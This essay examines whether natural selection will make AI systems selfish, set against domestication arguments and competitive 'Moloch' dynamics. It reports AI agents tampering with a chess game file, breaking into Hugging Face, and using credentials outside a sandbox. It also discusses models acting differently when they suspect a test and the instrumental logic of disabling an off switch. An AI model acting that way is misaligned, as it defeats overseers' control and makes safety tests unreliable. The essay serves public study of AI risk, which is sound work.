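The ancestor filled the memory with about 375 copies of itself. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, and Ray worked out how one of them could arise. Programs in Tierra find their parts by searching for short labels. In the ancestor, the label 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. An error in a single instruction changed 1100 to 1110, so the program treated the start of its copying routine as the end of the program. It measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, producing an offspring with no copying routine.

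The short offspring couldn't reproduce on its own. But Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, and only stopped them from overwriting it. When the offspring searched for a copying routine and found none of its own, it used a neighbor's. Because it was shorter than this host, it had less code to copy.

Some programs with 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get around it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length, so the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were closely related, and some evolved into 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Finally, 27-instruction cheats got between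 these cooperators and took over their processors.

Tierra shows that exploitation can arise from one copying error, without intelligence or a goal, but it doesn't show that exploiters win. When parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts and died off, and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also help other programs coexist. In one test, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only eight were left. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite.

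The outcome also depended on rules that Ray had chosen. He gave each program processor time in proportion to sᵖ, where s is its length and p is a number he could set. Copying takes time roughly in proportion to length, so a program's rate of reproduction is roughly proportional to sᵖ⁻¹. This changes the advantage of being short:

| Processor time per turn | Reproduction rate of a 45-instruction program relative to an 80-instruction one |
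|---|---|
| Equal for all programs (p = 0) | 1.78 |
| Proportional to length (p = 1) | 1.00 |
| Proportional to length squared (p = 2) | 0.56 |

These figures assume that the parasite can always find a host. Ray studied the ecology in detail only in runs that favored small programs, where parasites were common. In one run that favored large programs, the programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

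Another system, Avida, isolates programs in protected memory and rewards them for logic tasks. Parasites had appeared on their own in Tierra, but in Avida the researcher Luis Zaman introduced them, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. They typically took 80% of a host's energy, and they made the hosts more diverse and eventually more complex. More recently, *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) found that the tasks an environment required changed how programs copied themselves.

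The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues regard selfish behavior as the default when selection operates in an open ecosystem. The experiments support this best where programs can use one another's code and processors. This limit is not very reassuring, because the internet has many stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which make it more like Tierra than Avida.

Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he used a simulated computer partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that nobody could eradicate. He also doubted that such programs would evolve much, because a random change to ordinary code almost always breaks it. This is much less of an obstacle for a language model, which can read the code, change it deliberately and test the result.

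### From selection to selfishness

Even if selection operates on AI, selfish AI might not win, as Boudry points out in Quillette. "Selfish" can mean two things. In one sense, a trait is selfish if it helps its bearers get copied more than their rivals, as any trait favored by selection does. A translation program that makes fewer mistakes and drives worse ones off the market is selfish in this sense, but its users are better off. Hendrycks's conclusion requires the other sense, in which AIs spread at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence "at the expense of humans." It even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Evidence that AI systems compete with each other doesn't show that traits of this kind will spread.

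Natural selection will favor AIs that harm people only if harming people goes along with being copied more. In the Price equation, this means that the covariance between w, a system's fitness, and z, the harm it does, must be positive. Suppose an agent that hides its mistakes wins 10% more customers, but in each generation there is a probability d that customers find out and abandon it. Its fitness relative to an honest agent is 1.1(1 − d), which exceeds 1 only if d is below about 9%. The outcome also depends on whether copies keep the trait. If d is 5%, the dishonest agent has an advantage of 4.5%, but developers can still eliminate the trait by training it out of more than about 4.3% of copies in each generation.

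Hendrycks has a good answer to this example. Concealment makes detection less likely, so selection would also favor agents that are better at hiding, and d would fall. Developers also can't train out behavior they haven't found. So his argument is much more convincing about deception than about harms that people can easily see.

The argument is also more convincing when the harm falls on someone who has no say in which agents are copied, because customers select agents that serve their own interests, which may differ from humanity's. A customer whose agent cheats them can switch to another. But if an agent helps its owner fix prices, the owner gains and will happily run more copies, while the public pays higher prices.

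Selfishness may not be the main danger, however, as Ramsey and Tao argue in "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026). An example from biology gives their view some support. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began filling the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. They spread because they could live on sunlight and water, and poisoning other organisms was a side effect. An AI system that spread because it was useful could likewise do great damage as a side effect, for example by using up resources that people need.

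Altruism can be dangerous too. Worker ants give up their own reproduction for the colony, and some colonies raid and kill their neighbors. An AI agent that accepted deletion to help other copies of the same model would be altruistic in the biological sense, and it might be harder to control than an agent that looked after only itself. The ants' genes are still selfish, but almost every trait that natural selection produces is selfish by that standard, so the word can't be used to distinguish dangerous AI from safe AI.

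### A major transition in evolution

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced the concept of major transitions in a 1995 book about the rare events that reorganized life, such as single cells joining to form animals. In a typical transition, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole and can no longer reproduce independently. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

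Müller and colleagues see early signs of another evolutionary transition in AI. Developers can combine parts of different models, which creates a new form of heredity, and teams of agents are starting to work as units. But they say two conditions are still missing, because people maintain the hardware and developers' deployment policies limit how freely AI can evolve. Szathmáry warns that if the transition did happen, AI might replace humans or at least dominate them.

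The theory gives no reason to think that another transition is due. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the earlier ones could easily not have happened and there may never be another. Seven or eight events over four billion years also provide almost no evidence about the next century.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could instead become a single evolutionary individual. Their abstract, reprinted in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), proposes that as the two grow more dependent on each other, selection could begin to act on them as a unit. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two kinds of microbe that produced complex cells. One became the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells and can no longer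 live outside them.

Rainey had discussed how this might work in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, in a scenario where parents pass AI algorithms on to their children. An AI that could spread only through one family's descendants would do badly if it harmed that family. Present AI systems don't spread this way. A company gives the same model to millions of unrelated people, and the model's success depends on how many of them keep using it, not on whether they have descendants.

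Even shared inheritance wouldn't remove every conflict. In most flowering plants, mitochondria pass only through the seeds, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant then makes more seeds. Many plants have evolved genes in the cell nucleus that counteract such mutations. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes still conflict after more than a billion years in the same cells.

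Rainey and Hochberg's idea is speculative, and its appeal depends on what would happen to the humans involved. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers acknowledge that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy, though they led to more complex and stable forms of life. Cells in a healthy body, for example, cannot multiply freely, and the body destroys many that start to. The two researchers expect the outcome to depend more on societies and institutions than on the technology. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI could form one evolutionary individual without forming one mind. People might therefore keep their own thoughts and wishes but lose much of their freedom to act on them.

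## The view that AIs are domesticated and will stay docile

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve, and that evolution in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures. They doubt that AI will become selfish too, because people decide which AI systems get copied and can choose docile ones, as dog breeders did. Some other writers go further and argue that AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, since they never had to struggle for existence. Friederich is much more worried than Boudry about how dangerous AI is overall, but their joint paper defends only the claim that natural selection gives no good reason to expect selfish AI while people control the copying.

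### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree. He placed evolving populations in a space whose dimensions are features that make selection more or less like the textbook cases. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, small changes in an organism usually make small differences to its fitness. A third is how much an organism's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on luck. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still score low on some of these dimensions. For example, cells in a growing body multiply at different rates, but mostly because of where they are.

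Boudry and Friederich are mainly concerned with how far intelligent agents direct AI's evolution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used this dimension to describe how people deliberately reshape languages, laws and other traditions. Developers direct AI's evolution by choosing which variants to make and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more, because a selector who knew what they wanted would determine what spread even if the variants were random.

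Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI undergoes it, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what spreads. They agree with Hendrycks and Godfrey-Smith that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance for biology. But the difference does help predict how an animal will behave, since a wolf's puppy is more likely to bite than a spaniel's.

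This criticism seems right, though a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. When developers borrow from one another, a selfish trait is less likely to build up gradually within one lineage, but a bad trait that arises once can spread through the whole industry. The case for docility therefore depends more on what people select for than on AI's position in Godfrey-Smith's space.

### The comparison with dogs

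Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression. People often kill a dog that attacks them or stop it from breeding. Suppose that 20% of dogs are aggressive, that breeders let 90% of gentle dogs reproduce but only 30% of aggressive ones, and that puppies always take after their parents. The aggressive share falls to about 8% in one generation and below 3% in two. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold for these dogs as they do for wolves, but the covariance between fitness and aggression in the Price equation is negative.

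Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in a similar position to domesticated animals. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, and they had good commercial reasons to avoid a system that ignored its users. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution, but Boudry argues that it is still domesticated because an agent gets to produce offspring mainly by scoring well on coding tests that people chose.

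An AI that is domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill while keeping full control of their copying.

Competition might push AIs to want the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, yet both industries became much safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators and courts punish carelessness. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

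These examples do show that competition needn't erode safety. But both industries learned much from accidents, which were visible and which the rest of the world survived. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its failures in advance as they can for a reactor, and engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but they also say that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

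Boudry and Friederich also concede that feral AI would be a grave danger. They would expect AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power over many generations to become selfish and resist being switched off. An accident or a reckless person could start such a process, and Boudry now thinks that somebody probably will at some point. They add that an AI system that escaped human control might plan its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This is less comforting than it sounds, because the AI would then choose the selection criteria.

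A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs descend from dogs that people bred and keep many of their traits, so feral AI might start out fairly docile too. The biological evidence partly supports this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for life in nature, but that many have established themselves there anyway. Inherited docility would delay any danger from feral AI, for a period that depends on how fast the systems changed.

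### Drives without evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a simpler argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because their ancestors competed for food and mates, whereas AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired those instincts. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued similarly that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that people who expect a clever machine to want power are projecting human psychology onto it. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) uses the computer in the film *2001*, which begs an astronaut not to disconnect it, as an example of the same mistake.

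Boudry and Friederich say that AI, like dogs, undergoes selection that favors docility, while Zador and LeCun say that AI skipped the kind of history that produces drives. If developers started selecting for aggression, the first argument would fail, but the second might still hold.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops the second argument in the most detail. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, and dies if it stops. Natural selection therefore gave animals what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill, and pain and fear prevent other fatal mistakes. Heylighen argues that a language model has nothing like this. Staff at the data center keep its power on, and if the power fails, the model does nothing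 to restore it. Its goals come from its users. Because people select AI for usefulness, he expects it to flatter them rather than dominate them, and he worries that chatbots may encourage users' delusions.

Heylighen explains convincingly where animals got their drives. To show that AI lacks such drives, he would also have to show that they can't arise any other way. Abilities that evolved in animals can sometimes be engineered, as flight was in aircraft.

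Another way is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, and Heylighen himself says that they absorb human values from it. He thinks these are mainly ethical values, because authors usually write what their readers will find acceptable. But human writing is also full of people who want to live, and of stories about machines that want to. Boudry even attributes the deceptive behavior of language models to their having learned from people with "foibles and inner demons". This explanation is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that unethical continuations are very improbable.

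The engineer Eric Drexler, quoted in Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, writes that "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model after each batch of examples, and nothing in this process corresponds to a wolf starving because it hunts poorly. Drexler adds that many AI products consist of dozens of specialized models that start up for a task and then stop, so there may be no single lasting entity with an interest in its own survival.

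This seems correct as a description of most training, and it means that a model gets no direct reward for surviving. But training on long tasks rewards whatever helps finish them, which can include getting past obstacles. Companies also select whole systems when they decide which ones to release. A group of short-lived programs can pursue a lasting goal if they pass on notes, much as a company can outlast all its employees.

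### Survival as a means to an end

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, which doesn't depend on evolution. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

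Suppose a robot told to fetch coffee succeeds 95% of the time if nobody switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it can first disable its off switch without making the task harder, its chance rises to 95%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee would therefore disable the switch, even though its own survival is not one of its goals.

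A more general version concerns all possible goals. Suppose an agent can reach any of ten outcomes if it keeps running, but only one other outcome if it shuts down. If its goal assigns each outcome a random value, all eleven are equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is best for only one goal in eleven. If the agent could reach a thousand outcomes by running, shutting down would be best for about one goal in a thousand.

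However, developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a system to care about more than coffee. If the robot regards disabling the switch as worse than losing 9.5% of the coffee's value, it will leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence is therefore compatible with successful domestication, but it does show that a system can have a reason to resist shutdown by default. Training has to outweigh that reason in every situation where it arises, including ones nobody tested.

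Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that an intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had been describing a test in which a chatbot appeared to want to survive. But the test's designers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had spelled out how it might copy itself to another server. The test is therefore weak evidence of a spontaneous wish to survive, though it is reasonable evidence that a model can treat survival as a means to another goal.

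Boudry wrote in Quillette that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. He argues elsewhere that the word "goal" misleads people because animals have lasting drives that they can't set aside and that are tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow and context-specific. A chatbot does nothing unless someone prompts it. His favorite example is chess computers, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

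A chess computer can only choose chess moves, so it has no way to resist its owner even if resisting would help it win. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer's command line and asked them to beat a strong chess program. Some of them altered the file that recorded the pieces' positions. A goal and a wider range of actions were enough for them to do this, without an instinct for dominance.

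Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They sought access that nobody had given them as a means to a narrow goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. This is harder to fit with Boudry's picture of systems that want nothing beyond what somebody programmed into them, though he could fairly reply that a hacking test encourages hacking.

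Heylighen has a different objection, based on the frame problem in AI research. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of its actions would never finish. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible versions, far too many for any computer to check. "Eliminate all obstacles" is unworkable as a goal for the same reason, because the obstacles to making paperclips are too many to list and include termites, rust and sunspots. Language models avoid the problem by considering only plausible next steps. Heylighen thinks their standard of plausibility includes human values, so no such model would suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory.

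The calculation rules out a perfect optimizer, but an agent can be dangerous without being perfect. Heylighen counts about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves in chess, and programs play superb chess while examining only a tiny fraction of them. People likewise seek money without listing everything they might buy. His point about plausible steps is better, and it probably explains why today's models rarely propose anything as strange as the paperclip factory. It applies less well to models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that work, whether or not a human author would have thought of them.

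AI might also come to control a great deal without resisting anyone. *Instrumental succession* describes a gradual route in which people build AI to pursue useful things such as resources and knowledge, then hand over more decisions as it becomes better at making them. According to the paper, an AI with no single final goal is unlikely to become a paperclip maximizer. Human control could still fade simply because the growth people started continued. Docility offers little protection against this, because an obedient system will accept all the responsibility people give it.

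### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues criticized the comparison with domestication in their April 2026 paper in PNAS. Boudry responded with a commentary in the same journal, a shorter version of his essay about the brooms, and Müller and colleagues replied in July.

Their main objection concerns correlated traits. Breeding animals for milk leaves human control intact, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, notes that thousands of years of breeding even made animals easier to control. But selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken human control, because cognitive ability is the advantage that let people control animals.

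The size of this risk depends on how strongly ability correlates with skill at evading control. Suppose the correlation among candidate models is 0.3. If developers keep models that score one standard deviation above average on tests of ability, those models will also be about 0.3 standard deviations better at evasion. Ten such rounds would add about 3 standard deviations if the correlation and the variation among models stayed the same. In dairy animals, the correlation between milk yield and skill at escaping is presumably close to zero.

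Selection for one trait often changes others. Soubki and colleagues compare their results on sycophancy with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues recommend that developers track unwanted traits throughout training, not only in the finished model.

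Even breeding for milk had side effects. As dairy cows gave more milk in the late 20th century, they became less fertile. American breeders began selecting for fertility as well in the early 2000s, and it started to recover. They could fix the problem because a cow that fails to get pregnant is easy to spot.

Boudry replies that a system more able to escape doesn't necessarily want to escape more. This distinction is sound, and the calculation above covers only ability. If a system never had a reason to evade control, its skill at doing so wouldn't matter. But instrumental convergence could give it a reason, and a more capable system can cause the same harm with fewer lapses. Müller and colleagues add in their reply that usefulness and controllability trade off, which seems true of at least some features. For example, an agent that asks permission before each step is easier to control but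 slower.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also argue that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose weights its developer has published. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals might select for skill at getting past filters. Selfish traits could return at these later stages.

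Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always had many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and breeds, often without any plan. He thinks this variety among selectors makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dogs have diverged into hundreds of breeds. Like a cigarette, a model trained to be addictive is harmful because of what its makers wanted.

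He is probably right that AI systems as a whole won't converge. But the risk of catastrophe may depend more on the worst system than on the typical one. If a thousand groups each modify a model and each has a 0.1% chance of producing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Unlike a vicious dog, a dangerous program can be in many places at once. Regulators therefore need to look at how people deploy and modify models as well as at the original developers. Rana and Singh propose a risk assessment that would do this by examining the whole system around a model for the ingredients of evolution.

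Müller and colleagues also ask who was controlling whom when people bred things they crave, selecting sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger effect. Boudry finds this talk of control redundant, since human desires already explain the result. His explanation is simpler, but it doesn't make the result any better for someone with an addiction.

### Deception without offspring

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems already deceive people. Boudry doubts that this counts as deception. In biology, he says, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the eyes fool birds. He argues that a deployed language model's future copying doesn't depend at all on whether it fools anyone. If someone places it in a story about a rogue AI, it will write what a rogue AI would say, just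 as it will write declarations of love in a romance.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, especially if the system can also act. They are clearly right about the harm, because someone who pays a false invoice loses the same amount whether the system that wrote it evolved to deceive or learned to in training.

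Boudry's definition matters more for whether deception will increase. If deception doesn't help systems get copied, selection won't favor it, and developers who notice it will train it out. But the claim that a model has no reproductive stake is too strong. Developers choose which models to release and build on partly by how they behave in tests, so a model that successfully hides its faults is more likely to have successors.

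Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this. They argued that an AI system would have to be selfish before it would deceive its selectors to protect itself, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. They also thought that a Darwinian explanation would need many generations of increasingly selfish systems, with developers failing to respond at any stage. This is a good objection to the idea that selfishness must build up slowly through natural selection, but it doesn't rule out deception from other causes. A system with an ordinary goal might hide something because disclosing it would stop the system from finishing. Training can also reward concealment directly if the people giving the rewards mistake a hidden error for a correct answer.

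### Judging by outward behavior

Müller and colleagues warn that tests of outward behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. This warning applies even to AI that people control. Boudry agrees that judging AI by its behavior carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders have always judged dogs this way.

The number of tests limits what developers can learn from them. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would have only a 1% chance of showing up in those tests. If people gave the model 100 million similar tasks a day, the fault would appear in about 100 of them. Dog breeders never faced this problem on the same scale, because no dog has millions of identical copies.

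Faster progress can make a bad test more harmful. In a mathematical model by Lo and Zhao, agents generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator measures slightly the wrong thing, generating more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behavior sooner, while their scores keep improving. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection favors no helpful behavior if people are too inaccurate in rewarding the AI lineages that helped them.

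AI models also differ from dogs in that they increasingly know when they are being assessed. This complicates the recent evidence, much of which at first seems to support Boudry. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI acted as a breeder does with an aggressive dog, at considerable commercial cost. However, the episode also shows that ordinary development can produce a more deceptive model even when nobody wants one.

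Anthropic's results improved from one model to the next. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model isolated. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Boudry had written that companies respond to bad behavior by retraining their models, which he called "domestication working as advertised". The drop of more than 90% fits that description well.

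But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that misbehaves in 30% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test, would misbehave in only 1.2% of tests (0.04 × 0.3) if it suspected a test 96% of the time. A model that misbehaves 1.2% of the time everywhere would get the same score, but the first model could misbehave 25 times as often in real use.

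Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 resembles the first of these models. The institute's tests were not the sandbox tests, and a model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Researchers can check by looking separately at the tests in which the model expressed no suspicion. About 40 of 1,000 tests would fit this description, and the two-faced model would misbehave in about 12 of them. This check works only if the model's written reasoning reveals its suspicions. Otherwise, researchers need tests that are indistinguishable from real work, or ways to examine what happens inside the model.

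Developers can't yet be sure whether they are selecting for docility or for skill at passing tests, so the practical dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that when society could collapse, people should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause deaths, and blames it for delaying nuclear power and Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. For AI that people still control, he would rely on developers to notice bad behavior and train it out, though they can't do this for behavior that stays hidden from them.

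## The view that long-run competition will erode human values

Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, competition among the owners could produce a future that none of them would choose. On this view, anything that doesn't help a competitor survive and grow will eventually disappear, including leisure, art and perhaps consciousness. Hendrycks expects AIs to become selfish, but this argument depends only on competitors falling behind whenever they spend resources on things they enjoy.

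Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that past progress, including the emergence of minds, language and rising living standards, is weaker evidence than it looks that evolution will keep leading somewhere good. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the other planets and look back on a long run of success.

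He then imagines a world of uploads, minds copied from human brains into computers. Some uploads hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to run their personal lives. Those who insist on thinking for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy might end up consisting of modules that trade with one another but aren't conscious, which Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull work.

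Play might survive as a form of display, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because uploads can reproduce without courtship and an auditor could check their abilities using fewer resources. He argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, which seems right.

### The cost of spending 1%

Suppose two firms start with equal resources, which grow by 2% a year before any spending. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its resources each year on things it values for their own sake, so its resources grow by 0.98% a year (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098).

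| Years | Firm that reinvests everything | Firm that spends 1% | Second firm's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 131 | 0.65% |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 17,200 | 0.004% |

The second firm loses nearly all its influence even as it becomes 17,200 times richer. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat from extinction, but he considers it a disaster too, because the winners use up matter and energy that others would have put to better use. He also doubts that the losers could protect their property forever. And if growth stopped, the second firm would live off its capital, which would halve about every 69 years.

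The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the second firm spent 1% of its income instead of 1% of its resources, it would take about 3,500 years to fall to half its rival's size. Luck also matters, since a single accident that cost the first firm 30% of its resources would wipe out about 35 years of its advantage. The result also assumes that the spending brings no competitive benefit, which isn't true of holidays that keep good staff from leaving.

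### Subsistence wages and the space frontier

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that cheap copying of digital workers would drive wages down to subsistence. Suppose a digital worker costs $5,000 a year to run and does work that pays $50,000. Each extra copy earns its owner $45,000 a year, so owners keep making copies until competition brings the wage down to about $5,000. A human who needs $15,000 a year to live can no longer make a living from that work. Hanson expects most uploads to find their lives worth living, and doesn't regard this outcome as a dystopia.

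The economics is sound if anyone can make copies and many suppliers compete. But it is a forecast only about wages, and people who own land or computer hardware could become much richer while wages fell. It also matters whether the copies can be harmed, because if they feel nothing, a subsistence wage is just the running cost of a machine.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies selection to the settlement of space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T the time between them. Each colony launches N seeds, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Colonists at the very front of the wave are those with the highest speed, x/T, that they can sustain, which requires

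N/A ≥ 1

If a colony can launch a million seeds and one in 100,000 survives, then N/A, the average number of survivors, is 10. With that margin, colonists could leave sooner with fewer seeds, or fly farther and lose more of them, and those who did would pull ahead. This continues until N/A falls to 1 and each colony at the front only just replaces itself. By then the colonists at the front devote everything to speed, whatever the first settlers cared about.

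Hanson's conclusion assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, that colonies differ in their values and act independently, and that the wave of colonization has lasted many generations. He says other assumptions would also be reasonable. *Space races* notes that settlers who travel very long distances in one go would need only a few generations, which gives selection little time to work. A 1% disadvantage per generation leaves 98% of the original ratio after two generations, but only 0.004% after a thousand. Hanson's model also doesn't imply that colonists use up everything. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up and may leave large regions full of unused resources.

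### Alexander's fish farms

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He named the process after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem because its results look as if somebody had planned them, even though everyone hates them.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution. Others copy him. Once 400 have disconnected, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone had a filter, while those who still use filters earn $300. Each remaining farmer still gains $299 by disconnecting, so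 farmers keep doing it until nobody earns anything.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. It wouldn't change in the farming example, at least if being 95% selfish means that a farmer values a dollar lost by someone else at five cents. His filter costs $300. It saves him $1 and saves the other farms $999, which he values at about $50. He would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents for the filter to be worth its cost to him. A fine of more than $299 for disconnecting the filter would work much better, and even selfish farmers should vote for it.

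Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, solved a similar problem in the 1970s by agreeing on a system to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licenses, divided the area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. They knew one another and could see who was cheating, which is often not true of companies and armies.

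Alexander acknowledges that most of life hasn't sunk to subsistence. In excerpts collected in *Notes From Moloch*, he attributes this to excess resources, physical limits, competitors' frequent need to please people, and coordination. He sees only coordination as a good reason for hope, since technology could remove the others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that such despair assumes nearly perfect competition, which is rare in practice. Mowshowitz seems right about the present, but Alexander is mainly concerned about a future in which competition becomes fiercer.

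### Machines that maintain themselves

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of AI safety research, make the broader claim that any machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself without people must evolve towards conditions that kill us. They argue that this would happen even if a single AI ran all of the machinery.

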